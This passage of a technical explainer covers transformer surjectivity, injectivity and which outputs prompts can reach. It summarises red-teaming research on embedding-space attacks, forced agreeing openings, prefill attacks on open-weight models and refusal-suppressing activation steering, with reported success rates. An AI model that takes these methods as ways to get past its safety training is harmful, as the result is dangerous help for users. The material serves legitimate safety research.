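The final normalisation therefore limits how probable a token can become. For example, in a model with two tokens, stored as (1, 0) and (0, 1), and normalised vectors of length $\sqrt{2}$, the first token is most probable when the normalised vector is (1, −1), which gives it a probability of 0.88. Without the final normalisation, an attacker could bring that probability as close to 1 as they liked.

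The ceiling does not matter for greedy decoding, which needs only the top score. The condition above is also stricter than necessary. For example, if two tokens are stored as (1, 0) and (2, 1), the first fails the condition because its dot product with itself is 1 and with the other is 2. But $h = (0, -1)$ still ranks it first, with a score of 0 against −1.

*Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez, 2022) uses the exact condition for when a token can never get the highest score, which is that its vector lies inside the convex hull of the other tokens' vectors. The convex hull is the set of all weighted averages of those vectors. The token's score is then the same weighted average of the other tokens' scores, so it cannot exceed the highest of them. If the scoring formula adds a constant to each score, the length of $h$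 also matters, and a token may get the highest score only when $h$ is longer than the model can produce.

"Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice" describes a program that searches for an input vector that gives each token the highest score. Where the search fails, the program uses linear programming to determine whether such a vector exists. Every token had one in all seven language models tested, including GPT-2. Of 143 translation models, 13 had tokens that could never come first, and almost all of these were rare fragments. A token can never come first if other tokens' vectors surround its own, which is unlikely in thousands of dimensions. In the paper's simulation with 10,000 random vectors, the expected number of surrounded vectors was zero beyond about 30 dimensions.

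The search covered every vector with entries between −100 and 100, including many that a final normalisation would never produce. It suggests that an attacker can probably force any token in GPT-2, but does not prove it.

### Finding the inputs for GPT-2

Jiang and Haghtalab also tested the theorem on GPT-2 by searching for the input vectors behind 45 texts. Twenty were sentences of 7 to 37 words from *New York Times* articles published in 2025, which GPT-2, released in 2019, could not have seen. The other 25 were strings of random tokens from the vocabulary, with lengths of 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 50.

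The search solves for one position at a time. It starts with the first input vector at zero and adjusts it by 200 steps of gradient descent to reduce the squared distance between the model's first output vector and the target. It then holds that vector fixed and moves on to the second position, again taking 200 steps, and so on. This works because the attention mask hides later positions from earlier ones, so adding a new vector doesn't change the earlier outputs.

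The search succeeded for all 45 texts, at about 10 seconds per token on one GPU. At that speed, the 25 random strings, 650 tokens in all, take a little under two hours. Gradient descent is not guaranteed to succeed, so this is useful evidence that such inputs can be found in practice, at least for one small, old model.

In the experiment, the attacker's search freely chose the input vector at every position, so none of the output tokens went back into the model. In ordinary generation, the second position would have received the embedding of the first word GPT-2 wrote.

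The smallest GPT-2 has a width of 768, so producing a string of 37 tokens this way means setting 28,416 numbers. Choosing 37 tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 takes fewer than 600 bits. The input vectors could easily have encoded the whole sentence, with none of it coming from the model. For that reason, Jiang and Haghtalab warn against treating a reproduced sentence as proof that a model trained on it.

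### An input that exists may be hard to find or useless

Brouwer's theorem proves that the input exists but gives no method for finding it. Brouwer later founded a movement that rejected proofs of this kind, an irony noted in Theorem of the Day. Jiang and Haghtalab accept that finding an input may be intractable in the worst case, but argue that this offers little protection, because an attacker needs to succeed only on some harmful outputs. Schwinn and colleagues' attack took a second or two per request, which supports this argument for attacks on embeddings.

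A more basic limit is that the attacker must already know the output. To get a particular paragraph from a model, they have to specify the vectors for that paragraph, which is much like asking the model to repeat it. The theorem doesn't help them get a stranger's address or a dangerous recipe that they don't have. It would also hold for an untrained transformer, or for one whose steps all output zero, so that it copies its input to its output.

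Attackers who want information they don't already have specify only a harmless opening and let the model write the rest, as Schwinn and colleagues did. Surjectivity guarantees that some input produces the opening, but the rest depends on what the model has learned and how it continues from its own words. Jiang and Haghtalab leave open how much of an output an attacker must already know to get the rest.

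Having to know the output is less of an obstacle when the output is a movement, because someone who wants a drone to hit an object may know exactly what path it should take. Jiang and Haghtalab prove a version of the theorem for a walking robot whose transformer alternately reads its sensors and its own previous actions. For almost any sequence of actions, some sequence of observations leads to it. Their proof lets the attacker choose each observation vector freely, but a real robot computes these vectors from sensor readings, which may not be able to produce every vector.

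The robot's transformer is surjective even though it reads its own outputs, because it receives a new observation before every action, and the attacker can choose each observation freely. A chatbot receives no new input between the tokens of its reply, and Jiang and Haghtalab prove that surjectivity then fails by the second output vector.

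## Why the proof fails once the model reads its own output

The surjectivity proof and the GPT-2 search both let an attacker set one input vector for each output vector they want. In ordinary generation, the attacker controls only the prompt, and the model supplies every later input.

Suppose an attacker wants the one-number function $x + 2\sin x$ from the worked example to output 10 and then 20. If they can set both inputs, they enter about 8.03 and then about 19.24. If the function instead receives its first output as its second input, that input is 10, and the second output is $10 + 2\sin 10$, or about 8.91, instead of 20.

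Attention carries information from the prompt to later positions, so the attacker has some influence over a language model's second output. But Jiang and Haghtalab prove that this influence is not enough to steer the second output anywhere the attacker wants, however long the prompt is and even if the attacker sets its embeddings freely.

### How far a network can move a vector

Call the network $T$ and the prompt's vectors $a_1, \dots, a_n$. The theorem considers a model that produces one output vector, appends it to the sequence, and runs again:

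$$b_1 = T(a_1, \dots, a_n)_n, \qquad b_2 = T(a_1, \dots, a_n, b_1)_{n+1}$$

The subscript on $T$ gives the position whose output the model uses. The first vector, $b_1$, can still be anything, since the surjectivity theorem covers a single pass through the network, but the proof fails at $b_2$.

In one transformer layer, the attention step adds a vector $A_i$ to the vector $x_i$ at position $i$, and the feed-forward step then adds a vector $F_i$. The layer's output therefore differs from its input by $A_i + F_i$, and $A_i$ and $F_i$ each have a maximum length.

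The attention output $A_i$ is bounded because it is a weighted average of the vectors $V\,\mathrm{LN}(x_j)$, with nonnegative weights that sum to one. Normalisation keeps every $\mathrm{LN}(x_j)$ within some length $B$, and the matrix $V$ can stretch a vector by at most a fixed factor $\lVert V \rVert$. An average of vectors is never longer than the longest of them, so $\lVert A_i \rVert \le \lVert V \rVert B$ however long the prompt is.

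The feed-forward step also receives a normalised vector, so, as in the fixed-point proof, $\lVert F_i \rVert \le M_F$ for some number $M_F$. One layer can thus move a vector by at most $\lVert V \rVert B + M_F$. Adding up these limits over all the layers gives a constant $C$ for the whole network:

$$\lVert T(x)_i - x_i \rVert \le C \quad \text{for every input sequence } x \text{ and every position } i$$

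At position $n+1$ the input is $b_1$ and the output is $b_2$, which means that

$$\lVert b_2 - b_1 \rVert \le C.$$

Any pair of vectors further apart than $C$ is impossible, which completes the proof.

Suppose a network has 12 layers and each can move a vector by at most 5, so that $C = 60$. If $b_1$ is the zero vector, $b_2$ has length at most 60, so no prompt can be followed by the zero vector and then a vector of length 100.

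An attacker who can set the second input directly can produce this pair. Surjectivity guarantees an input that produces the vector of length 100, and that input must have a length between 40 and 160 because the network cannot move it by more than 60. During generation, the input at that position is the zero vector, so the output's length is at most 60. The fixed-point proof relies on this limit on movement, but the same limit can prevent an attacker from reaching a target when they cannot choose the starting point.

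Most pairs $(b_1, b_2)$ are impossible. Among vectors of width 768, as in the smallest GPT-2, and length up to 120, those within 60 of any given $b_1$ fill at most $(60/120)^{768}$ of the region, or about 1 part in $10^{231}$. The definition of almost always surjective allows for exceptional weights and a measure-zero set of missing outputs, but here most outputs are missing whatever the weights. The same limit applies at every later step, so $b_3$ must lie within 60 of $b_2$.

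The theorem shows only that $C$ is finite, not how large it is. For a network with large weights, $C$ may be so large that the theorem excludes only pairs nobody would want.

### Unreachable vectors and unreachable texts

The theorem's model feeds back the raw vector $b_1$. An ordinary language model uses $b_1$ to choose a token and feeds back that token's row of the embedding table. If $e$ is that row, the argument above gives $\lVert b_2 - e \rVert \le C$. The second output must then lie near the first token's embedding instead of near $b_1$, so it still cannot be an arbitrary vector.

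A few research models do work the way the theorem assumes. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) describes a modified GPT-2 that reads a question, then passes its last output vector back as the next input for a fixed number of steps before it starts to write words. Unlike in the theorem's network, the vectors first go through the final normalisation, which stops them from growing very large. They are also intermediate reasoning that the model does not turn into text, so a limit on them is not directly a limit on what the model can write.

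The theorem does not exclude any pair of tokens, even for the model it describes. If the model scores each token by its dot product with the output vector, with no added term, and uses greedy decoding, then dividing the output vector by 100 divides every score by 100, and the same token still comes first. A vector of length 1 therefore selects the same token as a vector of length 100 in the same direction. Two vectors of length 1 are at most 2 apart, well within the limit of 60, so the limit allows every pair of tokens that can each come first. This does not prove that some prompt produces each pair.

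This result (Jiang and Haghtalab's Theorem B.3) therefore shows that the surjectivity proof does not carry over to generation, but it does not identify any sentence that a chatbot cannot write. Finding such sentences requires feeding back the embeddings of the chosen tokens. *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues, 2026) does this to derive limits on the texts that prompts can produce.

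### An attacker needs only some outputs

Jiang and Haghtalab call the limitation arguably reassuring, since surjectivity in ordinary generation could have made chatbots vulnerable in more ways. But they also point out that a model that cannot produce some outputs may still produce every harmful one, because the missing outputs may all be harmless. An attacker who asks for instructions can also accept any of a huge number of wordings, as long as the instructions work.

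Their own account of jailbreaks makes the limitation look even less reassuring. They divide a harmful output into two parts, $y = ab$, where $a$ is a stock phrase of agreement that the attacker forces the model to begin with, and $b$ is the new information that the model then adds by itself.

Let $x$ be the request and $z$ whatever the attacker adds to it. The chance of getting a harmful answer is then at least

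$$p(a \mid x, z) \times P(\text{harmful continuation} \mid x, z, a).$$

Suppose that, given a plain request, the model opens its reply with $a$ one time in a million, and that half of the replies with this opening go on to give a harmful answer. Harmful answers that begin with $a$ then make up one in two million replies. If an attack raises the probability of the opening to 0.9 and half of those replies still turn harmful, the share rises to 45%. The attacker has controlled perhaps ten tokens of a reply that may run to several hundred. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) finds that a short prompt has only a limited effect on the later part of a long output, but this attack only needs to control the opening, because the model continues from there.

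The second factor matters as much as the first, because a model may agree and then refuse. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) instructs its judge model to ignore sentences that merely agree to the request, and to count a reply as safe if it agrees but gives no actual instructions.

During generation, surjectivity guarantees the attacker only the first output vector, and so at most the first token of the opening $a$. For the rest of $a$, the attacker depends on a search like that of Schwinn and colleagues, which is not guaranteed to succeed.

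### Why the opening decides so much

Ordinary text can also make a model open its reply with agreement. *Jailbroken* (2023) describes prompts that instruct the model to do this. The instruction looks harmless, and training penalises models for refusing harmless instructions, so the model tends to follow it. Once it has, it is unlikely to continue with a refusal. When *Jailbroken* replaced the phrase of agreement with a neutral greeting, GPT-4 stopped giving harmful replies, which suggests that the content of the opening mattered and not just the extra instruction.

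Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, trace this to refusal training, which mainly changes how replies begin. On a set of 330 harmful requests, the chat version of Llama 2 7B began 96.1% of its replies with one of two stock refusal phrases. The base model, which has had no refusal training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when the researchers made its replies begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". For the base version of Google's Gemma 7B, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. These few opening words had most of the effect of refusal training, because text that begins with an apology for withholding something rarely goes on to provide it.

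They also compared the chat and base versions token by token along harmful answers, using KL divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The two versions differed strongly over the first few tokens and much less after that. When the researchers started the reply with the first few tokens of a harmful answer and let the chat models continue, the share of harmful replies rose from near zero to over 50% as they supplied more tokens.

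Qi and colleagues attribute this to the usual training, which does not reward a model for refusing after it has started a harmful reply. People who write example replies do not start by helping with a crime and then refuse. A later stage of training scores replies that the model generates, but by then the model has learned to open with a refusal, so it rarely produces a harmful opening and gets almost no practice at recovering from one. Qi and colleagues added such practice, using replies that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. The trained model then differed from the base model at later tokens too, and it often withstood common attacks better.

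Two years later, *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) found that forced openings still worked on nearly every open model tested. Someone who runs a model on their own computer can write the opening directly into the reply and let the model continue from there. In terms of the theorem, this attacker controls the prompt and the first few positions after it. The researchers tried 23 kinds of opening, in five variants each, on 179 requests. They counted a request as a success if two judge models, neither of which saw the opening, agreed that at least one of the 115 attempts got substantial help.

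By this measure, success was close to 100% for nearly all of the models and 75% for the most resistant one, a reasoning version of Alibaba's Qwen3-Next. The large number of attempts explains some of this. With 115 attempts and no forced opening, DeepSeek-R1 gave harmful answers to 83% of the requests. But the forced openings also had an effect. Kimi-K2-Thinking and Qwen3-Next refused most often without one. With a single kind of opening and five attempts per request, the success rate was above 90% on Kimi-K2-Thinking and on the non-reasoning version of Qwen3-Next. Larger models were generally no more resistant than smaller ones from the same family.

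*ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still treats the concentration of safety training in the first few tokens as a known property of current models. Its remedy still lets the start of a reply decide the rest, but makes the start harder to fake. The trained model first writes an assessment of the request, then a decision token that governs what follows. Its probabilities differ from the unaligned model's throughout the assessment, most of all around the decision, and the difference then fades. Since the two models behave alike after the decision, an attacker who can write the assessment and the decision into the reply might still get a harmful continuation.

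## Why prompts reach only isolated internal states

The limit on generation holds even for an attacker who can set the prompt's embeddings to any values. An attacker who can only type text has far less freedom, because they can only use rows of the embedding table, and the input vector that Jiang and Haghtalab prove exists will almost never be one of those rows.

The function $x + 2\sin x$ from the worked example gives 10 at an input of about 8.03. Now suppose that a model has only three tokens, with embeddings 7, 8 and 9. Their outputs are 8.31, 9.98 and 9.82, so no token gives 10. The function is still surjective over the real numbers, but a prompt can only supply these three inputs.

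### Counting the reachable states

Take one model and one of its layers. Each prompt produces one vector, or internal state, at its last position in that layer. A state is prompt-reachable if some actual prompt produces it, so there cannot be more reachable states than prompts. With a vocabulary of $|\mathcal{V}|$ tokens and a maximum length of $K$, the number of prompts is

$$|\mathcal{V}| + |\mathcal{V}|^2 + \dots + |\mathcal{V}|^K.$$

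With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a maximum length of 1,024, the number of possible prompts is finite, at about $10^{4{,}812}$. Even with no maximum length, you could list every prompt in order of length, so the reachable states would form a countable set, meaning that you could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on.

A countable set of points has zero volume, because balls of volume $\delta/2$, $\delta/4$, $\delta/8$, and so on around successive points cover the whole set with a total volume of at most $\delta$, which can be as small as you like. If you draw a vector at random from a continuous distribution, such as a bell curve in each coordinate, the probability that any prompt produces it is therefore zero. This holds for every layer and for any weights. Free control of the embeddings can produce every final output vector, but prompts can produce almost none of them.

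With a maximum prompt length, only finitely many internal states are reachable, so each has a region around it that contains no other reachable state. Zero volume alone would not guarantee this, because the fractions are countable and so have zero volume, yet there is a fraction between any two numbers.

### Two prompts almost never share a state

Counting prompts does not show whether two of them can produce the same state. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) that they almost never do. A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. Many researchers had assumed that language models are not injective, because their parts discard information. Normalisation, for example, gives nearly the same result for a vector and twice that vector.

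The proof fixes two different prompts, $s$ and $s'$, and lets the weights $\theta$ vary. Write $r(s;\theta)$ for the final-layer state at the last position, and measure how far apart the two prompts' states are:

$$h(\theta) = \lVert r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta) \rVert^2$$

The prompts collide for exactly those weights where $h(\theta) = 0$. The parts of the network are all real-analytic functions of the weights, meaning that they equal their Taylor series near any point, and so $h$ is real-analytic too. A real-analytic function cannot be zero throughout a region unless it is zero everywhere. Sine, for instance, is zero only at separate points. ReLU is not real-analytic, because it is zero for all negative numbers and then rises. So $h$ is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of measure zero.

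A single example with $h(\theta) \neq 0$ rules out the first possibility. If the prompts end in different tokens, we can set all the layers' weights to zero, so that each layer passes on its input unchanged, and give the two tokens different embeddings. If the prompts differ in length, we can keep the weights at zero and give their last positions different position vectors. If they differ only at an earlier position, we can set up one attention head so that the last position attends almost entirely to the first position where they differ.

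Each pair of prompts therefore collides only for a measure-zero set of weights. There are finitely many pairs, so the set of weights that makes at least one pair collide also has measure zero, and randomly initialized weights have probability zero of causing a collision.

Any finite number of gradient descent steps has zero probability of moving the weights into this exceptional set, so the probability of a collision stays zero. This is because each step is a real-analytic function of the weights, and outside another measure-zero set it cannot map a region with positive volume to a set with zero volume. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extends the argument to every layer and to smooth training methods such as Adam. The extension does not cover training that clips weights or gradients, or that rounds its updates.

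Someone can still build a model with collisions on purpose, for example by giving two tokens the same embedding. The theorem also assumes a real-analytic activation function in the feed-forward steps. Nikolaou and colleagues surveyed 18 model families, including Llama 3, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and all 18 use such a function.

They then searched trained models for collisions, counting two states as colliding if they were less than one millionth apart. They compared the states of 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages and code, about 5 billion pairs, and found no collisions in any model or layer. The smallest distance in Llama 3.1 8B was 0.001 in the first layer and 0.620 in the last. The closest pairs in the Llama and Mistral models were mostly pieces of code that differed only by a few line breaks at the end. For GPT-2 Small and Gemma 3 1B, they also took the ten prompts with the closest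 states and added every possible next token to each. None of the 343 billion resulting pairs collided.

### Recovering a prompt from its states

If each prompt has its own states, the states identify the prompt. Nikolaou and colleagues used this to build SIPIT, an algorithm that recovers a prompt from the states at every position of one layer. Because each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, the first state depends only on the first token. SIPIT tries tokens from the vocabulary until one gives the observed state, fixes that token, and moves to the second position.

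For a 20-token prompt and a vocabulary of 50,000, this takes at most a million tries, compared with the $10^{94}$ possible prompts of that length. Using gradients to choose which tokens to try first makes the search much faster. On GPT-2 Small, SIPIT recovered all 100 test prompts exactly, in 28 seconds on average. Trying tokens in random order took more than an hour.

The algorithm still finds the right token when the states are inexact, as long as the error in each state is less than half the distance between the two closest candidates. It recovered every prompt from versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B with weights compressed to 4 bits, after trying about 0.2% of the vocabulary per token. Nikolaou and colleagues point out that a company that stores or transmits internal states is in effect handling its users' text. The state at the last position should be enough to identify the whole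 prompt, but they leave an efficient method for that to future work.

### Steered states match no prompt

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, use these results to study activation steering. Their version adds a vector $v$, scaled by a number $\lambda$, to the state at every position of one layer. If $F$ computes a state from the earlier states and the current token, the steered states are

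$$\tilde r_i = F(\tilde r_{<i}, \tilde s_i) + \lambda v.$$

In some models, steering with a single vector switches refusal on or off, and researchers often cite this as evidence that refusal training is fragile. Mishra and colleagues ask whether any prompt could produce the same internal state as steering.

The proof takes $v$ to be random. At the first position, a steered state equals some prompt's natural state $r'$ only if $\lambda v = r' - F(\tilde s_1)$. There are only countably many such differences, so with probability one $\lambda v$ equals none of them. At later positions, the earlier steered states also depend on $v$, so the proof uses the squared distance between the steered and natural states, which is a real-analytic function of the weights and $v$ together. This function is not zero everywhere, so it is zero only on a set of measure zero.

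In practice, people compute steering vectors from the model's states instead of choosing them at random. They usually run the model on two sets of prompts, such as harmful and harmless requests, average the states in each set, and subtract one average from the other. A state steered this way still almost surely equals no prompt's state, even though the vector depends on the same weights as the state it is added to. Averages and differences of real-analytic functions are also real-analytic, so the same argument applies.

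This theorem requires that each set contain at least two prompts, that the prompts not all have the same length, and that no set have a position where all its prompts share a token. Mishra and colleagues write that all practical sets meet these conditions. Prompts in a chat format do not meet the last one as written, because they all begin and end with the same markers. That may not matter much, since the proof's comparison of final tokens fails only if every prompt in one set ends in the same token and every prompt in the other set ends in a different one.

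An adversary could also compute $v$ as the exact difference between the state being steered and another prompt's state. The two states would then match at that position, but Mishra and colleagues prove that they almost surely differ at the next, where a match would require a different vector. The proof assumes the same vector is used at every position. An adversary who could choose a new vector at each position could match any prompt's states one by one, but this would only reproduce that prompt's behavior.

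### Tests on three small models

Mishra and colleagues tested chat models of about 0.5 to 1 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They used one vector that suppresses refusal and another that makes the replies malicious, with ten prompts for each.

SIPIT recovered the prompts from the natural states in all three models. It failed at the first token on every steered state, because no token in the vocabulary produced a state close to the steered one. The theorem already implies that the states are not equal, but the experiment also showed that they were far apart compared with the near-zero distances for natural states.

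When the researchers forced SIPIT to pick the nearest token at each position, it usually reconstructed the original prompt, with an occasional wrong token. Given the reconstructed prompt, the model replied normally, without the steered behaviour. In the Llama model, even strong steering did not bring the states closer to those of other tokens.

SIPIT can only find a prompt of the same length as the original. To test longer prompts, Mishra and colleagues put up to 64 examples of harmful requests with compliant replies before the test request, which is a known way to weaken refusal. They then compared the states at the request and the reply with the steered states at the same positions. In the Llama model, the distance was smallest with no examples and grew as examples were added, even though the model refused less often with 32 or 64 examples. In the other two models and a 4-bit version of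 the Llama model, the distance grew only slightly.

They take this as a sign that the examples and the steering vector overcome refusal in different ways. The evidence is only suggestive, because any long text before a request changes the states that follow it, and the only baseline was a prompt with no examples. Fewer refusals also do not always mean more compliance. After 64 examples, the Llama model answered a request for a hacking program by proposing a social media campaign to promote a secure network.

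Preliminary searches with other methods also failed to match the steered states. An automatic prompt optimiser mostly produced prompts that told the model to repeat the steered reply. Soft prompts of up to 15 vectors, which the theorems do not cover, did not reproduce the steered replies either. The soft-prompt failure probably has more to do with the search than with the models, since Chen and colleagues could force random text with a single vector.

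### The same behaviour from different states

An attacker wants a particular reply and does not care which internal state produces it. Greedy decoding picks the token with the highest score, and a small change to the state usually doesn't change which token that is, so a whole region of states produces the same token. A steered state that no prompt can reach may lie in the same region as many reachable states.

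Nikolaou and colleagues added the sentence about the quick brown fox, without its last word, to the end of 10,000 random Wikipedia passages. All three models they tested predicted "dog", but no two passages led to the same state. In the final layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the closest two states were 6.2 apart, about ten times the smallest distance among the 100,000 ordinary prompts.

Two prompts that ask the same question in different words almost surely produce different internal states, even if the model answers both identically. It is therefore not unusual that a prompt's state fails to match a steered state, since it doesn't match other prompts' states either. No prompt produces the steered state, but that does not determine whether some prompt leads to the same reply.

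When Mishra and colleagues instructed the Llama model to copy out a steered reply, it did so word for word, but its internal states at those positions still differed from the steered ones. An attacker learns nothing from this, because the prompt already contains the reply.

Steering vectors have a similar ambiguity. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that large families of steering vectors produce indistinguishable model behaviour. For example, if a direction has no effect on later layers, adding it to a steering vector changes the model's internal state but not its output.

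*One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) addresses the reverse of Mishra and colleagues' question, namely whether steering can imitate a prompt. It proves that, for a certain family of states, adding one vector to the state of an existing token can change the output of an attention head exactly as an extra prompt token would. Outside that family, the error grows at most in proportion to the distance from it. This does not conflict with Mishra and colleagues' theorems, because the paper compares the output of a single attention head, not the whole state.

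Mishra and colleagues also tested how seven models respond to 572 harmful requests, first as written, then with a short fixed addition to the prompt, and finally with steering. One of the models is a version of Llama 3 8B with latent adversarial training, which teaches a model to refuse even when someone disturbs its internal states.

| Model | No attack | Simple prompt attack | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
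| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 55.9% | 99.7% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 270M | 49.8% | 99.3% | 99.0% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 47.7% | 77.4% | 100% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.1% | 96.0% | 98.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.7% | 98.1% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.8% | 92.8% | 99.0% |
| Llama 3 8B with latent adversarial training | 0% | 0% | 91.0% |

On five of the first six models, the prompt attack came within seven percentage points of steering or did slightly better. These models refused little under either attack, even though the theorems imply that no prompt produces the steered states. The scores come from searching replies for stock refusal phrases, so they probably overstate how many replies were harmful. Some of the scores without any attack are suspiciously high.

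The last row supports Mishra and colleagues' main conclusion, that successful steering does not by itself show that a model is vulnerable to prompts. Steering worked on 91% of requests, while the prompt attack worked on none. But that was a single attack with fixed wording, and a different prompt might have succeeded. In one caption, they make the stronger claim that "steered model behavior is not exhibited by any real prompt". The theorems prove this only for internal states, and the first six rows suggest that it is often false for behaviour when the goal is to overcome refusal.

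### Close matches and rounded numbers

The theorems exclude exact equality between a prompt's state and a steered one, but Mishra and colleagues leave open how close the two can come. The layers after the steered one compute continuous functions, so if a prompt's states were close enough to the steered states at every position, the model would give nearly the same probabilities as it does under steering.

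For long prompts, counting reachable states cannot settle whether every relevant vector has one close to it. Suppose the relevant states fill a ball in 768 dimensions, the width of the smallest GPT-2. A ball with a tenth of the radius has $10^{-768}$ of the volume, so it takes at least $10^{768}$ reachable states to put one within a tenth of the original ball's radius of every vector in it. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are already more prompts than that at a length of 164 tokens. But their states may bunch together in a small part of the ball, leaving vectors elsewhere without a close match.

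*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) trains steering methods to imitate the effect of a prompt on three models of up to 8 billion parameters, and measures closeness as the relative error between the steered and prompted states. Methods that steered at every layer learned quite different vectors from one another, even in layers where they all reproduced the prompted states faithfully. Here too the steering was trained to imitate a prompt, so the results do not show how close a prompt can come to an arbitrary steered state.

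Rounding is the other gap. The proofs assume real numbers with unlimited digits, but computers store each number in a few bits. Von Strauss calculates how much rounding a set of states can tolerate. If $m$ is the smallest distance between any two of them, no error smaller than $m/2$ can make two states coincide. Rounding each of $d$ coordinates to the nearest multiple of $\delta$ moves a state by at most $\sqrt{d}\,\delta/2$, so there are no collisions as long as

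$$\delta < \frac{m}{\sqrt{d}}.$$

Von Strauss tested whether rounding a model's internal states gives different texts the same state, using samples drawn from 100,000 texts. Rounding to 8 bits per number produced no collisions, but rounding to 4 bits produced 1,713 colliding pairs in Llama 3.1 8B, mostly in the deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions at 4 bits because they compressed the model's weights, whereas von Strauss rounded the states.

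Even at ordinary precision, some long prompts must collide, meaning they produce the same internal state. A state in Llama 3.1 8B takes up 65,536 bits, as does one of its embeddings. Each token from its vocabulary of about 128,000 carries about 17 bits, so there are more possible prompts of 3,900 tokens than possible states. The model accepts prompts many times that length.

Rounding also removes the basis of the zero-volume argument. Once the number of possible states is finite, a steering vector has some chance, however small, of producing a state that a prompt also produces. Mishra and colleagues say their theorems do not cover this case, but when they repeated the inversion test on the 4-bit version of the Llama model, the steered states again matched no token.

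## What theory says about the outputs prompts can produce

Prompts can reach almost none of a model's possible internal states, but texts are easier to reach because many different states lead to the same text. The number of short prompts still limits how many texts they can produce. However, other results show that, under certain assumptions, some prompt will produce a given kind of behaviour.

### Counting prompts against outputs

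With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, the $V^m$ prompts of $m$ tokens lead to at most $V^m$ different outputs under greedy decoding. But there are $V^n$ strings of $n$ tokens. When $n$ is larger than $m$, the share of those strings that the prompts can produce is at most

$$\frac{V^m}{V^n} = V^{-(n-m)}.$$

With a vocabulary of 50,000, 20-token prompts can produce at most about one in $10^{47}$ of all 30-token strings. Each additional output token divides that share by 50,000. Including shorter prompts barely changes the share, because there are 50,000 times as many 20-token prompts as 19-token ones.

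The counting argument proves that some texts can't be produced by any short prompt, although it doesn't identify them. It holds for any deterministic program that turns 20 tokens into 30, trained or not, but gives no limit once the prompt is as long as the output. Jiang and Haghtalab's limit on generation, by contrast, rules out some pairs of vectors but no pair of tokens.

Chat services usually sample, so one prompt can lead to many outputs, but a similar limit applies. Meyer and colleagues point out that if no prompt produces a text under greedy decoding, no prompt gives that text a probability above 50% under sampling. If a prompt did, each token in the text would also have a probability above 50%, given the prompt and the tokens before it, so greedy decoding would pick every one of them.

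The same reasoning extends to less probable texts. The probabilities of a prompt's possible outputs add up to one, so at most 1,000 different texts can each have a probability of 1 in 1,000 or more. Counting all of these raises the limit for 30-token strings from one in $10^{47}$ to one in $10^{44}$.

### Counting soft prompts

An attacker who sets the embeddings directly has far more inputs to choose from, but Meyer and colleagues show that this number is also limited. They assume that every coordinate lies between $-r$ and $r$, and that the model has finite precision $\varepsilon$, meaning that it gives the same output for any two inputs in the same cube with sides of length $\varepsilon$.

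An interval of length $2r$ has room for at most $1 + 2r/\varepsilon$ values spaced $\varepsilon$ apart. A soft prompt of $m$ vectors with $d$ numbers each has $dm$ coordinates. The number of soft prompts that the model can tell apart, and therefore the number of outputs under greedy decoding, is at most

$$\left(1 + \frac{2r}{\varepsilon}\right)^{dm}.$$

There are more strings of $n$ tokens than this, so some must be unreachable, as soon as

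$$n > m \cdot \frac{d \,\ln(1 + 2r/\varepsilon)}{\ln V}.$$

The threshold grows in proportion to $m$. Beyond it, the largest possible share of strings that are reachable falls by a factor of $V$ with each extra token.

For Pythia-160M, a small open research model, $d$ is 768, $V$ is 50,304 and the measured $r$ is about 64. Meyer and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to $2^{-10}$, the gap between 1 and the next number in 16-bit arithmetic. The threshold is then about 836 output tokens per input vector. Counting bits gives a slightly lower figure without any assumption about $r$. The vector holds 768 × 16 = 12,288 bits, enough to specify 787 output tokens at 15.6 bits each.

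The limit also covers token prompts, since every prompt is a sequence of embeddings, but counting the possible token prompts gives a much stricter limit. One token can produce at most 50,304 different outputs, while the formula allows about $10^{3{,}928}$ for one free vector.

### How close models come to the limit

Meyer and colleagues tested the limit with cramming, a procedure that Kuratov and colleagues had introduced. It works much like Schwinn and colleagues' attack, except that the search adjusts one to five soft vectors to force a whole chosen text instead of just an opening. An attempt succeeds only if greedy decoding from those vectors reproduces the text exactly. The targets were passages from old books and strings of random tokens, with 20 for each combination of text length and number of vectors. The models came from four families and had up to 3 billion parameters.

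For a fixed number of vectors, the search nearly always succeeded up to a certain length, beyond which the success rate dropped sharply. The length at which half the attempts succeeded grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of vectors. The curves for the Gemma and Llama models were less regular, but this length grew proportionally for them too.

Book passages stayed reachable at greater lengths than random strings. Meyer and colleagues suggest this is because a model can already predict much of what comes next in ordinary prose, so the vectors need to supply less information.

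The theoretical limit was 8 to 20 times the length that the search achieved per vector on book passages. For Pythia-160M the ratio was 9.2, which means about 90 tokens of prose per vector. Part of the gap comes from assuming that a model's states fill the whole region allowed by $r$, when they occupy a narrower one. Another part comes from treating all tokens as equally easy to produce. In the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, a single token had the highest score at 81% of the points sampled from the region containing the model's final states. Most tokens had the highest score in less than a millionth of that region. Correcting for both assumptions reduced the ratio to between 5 and 11.

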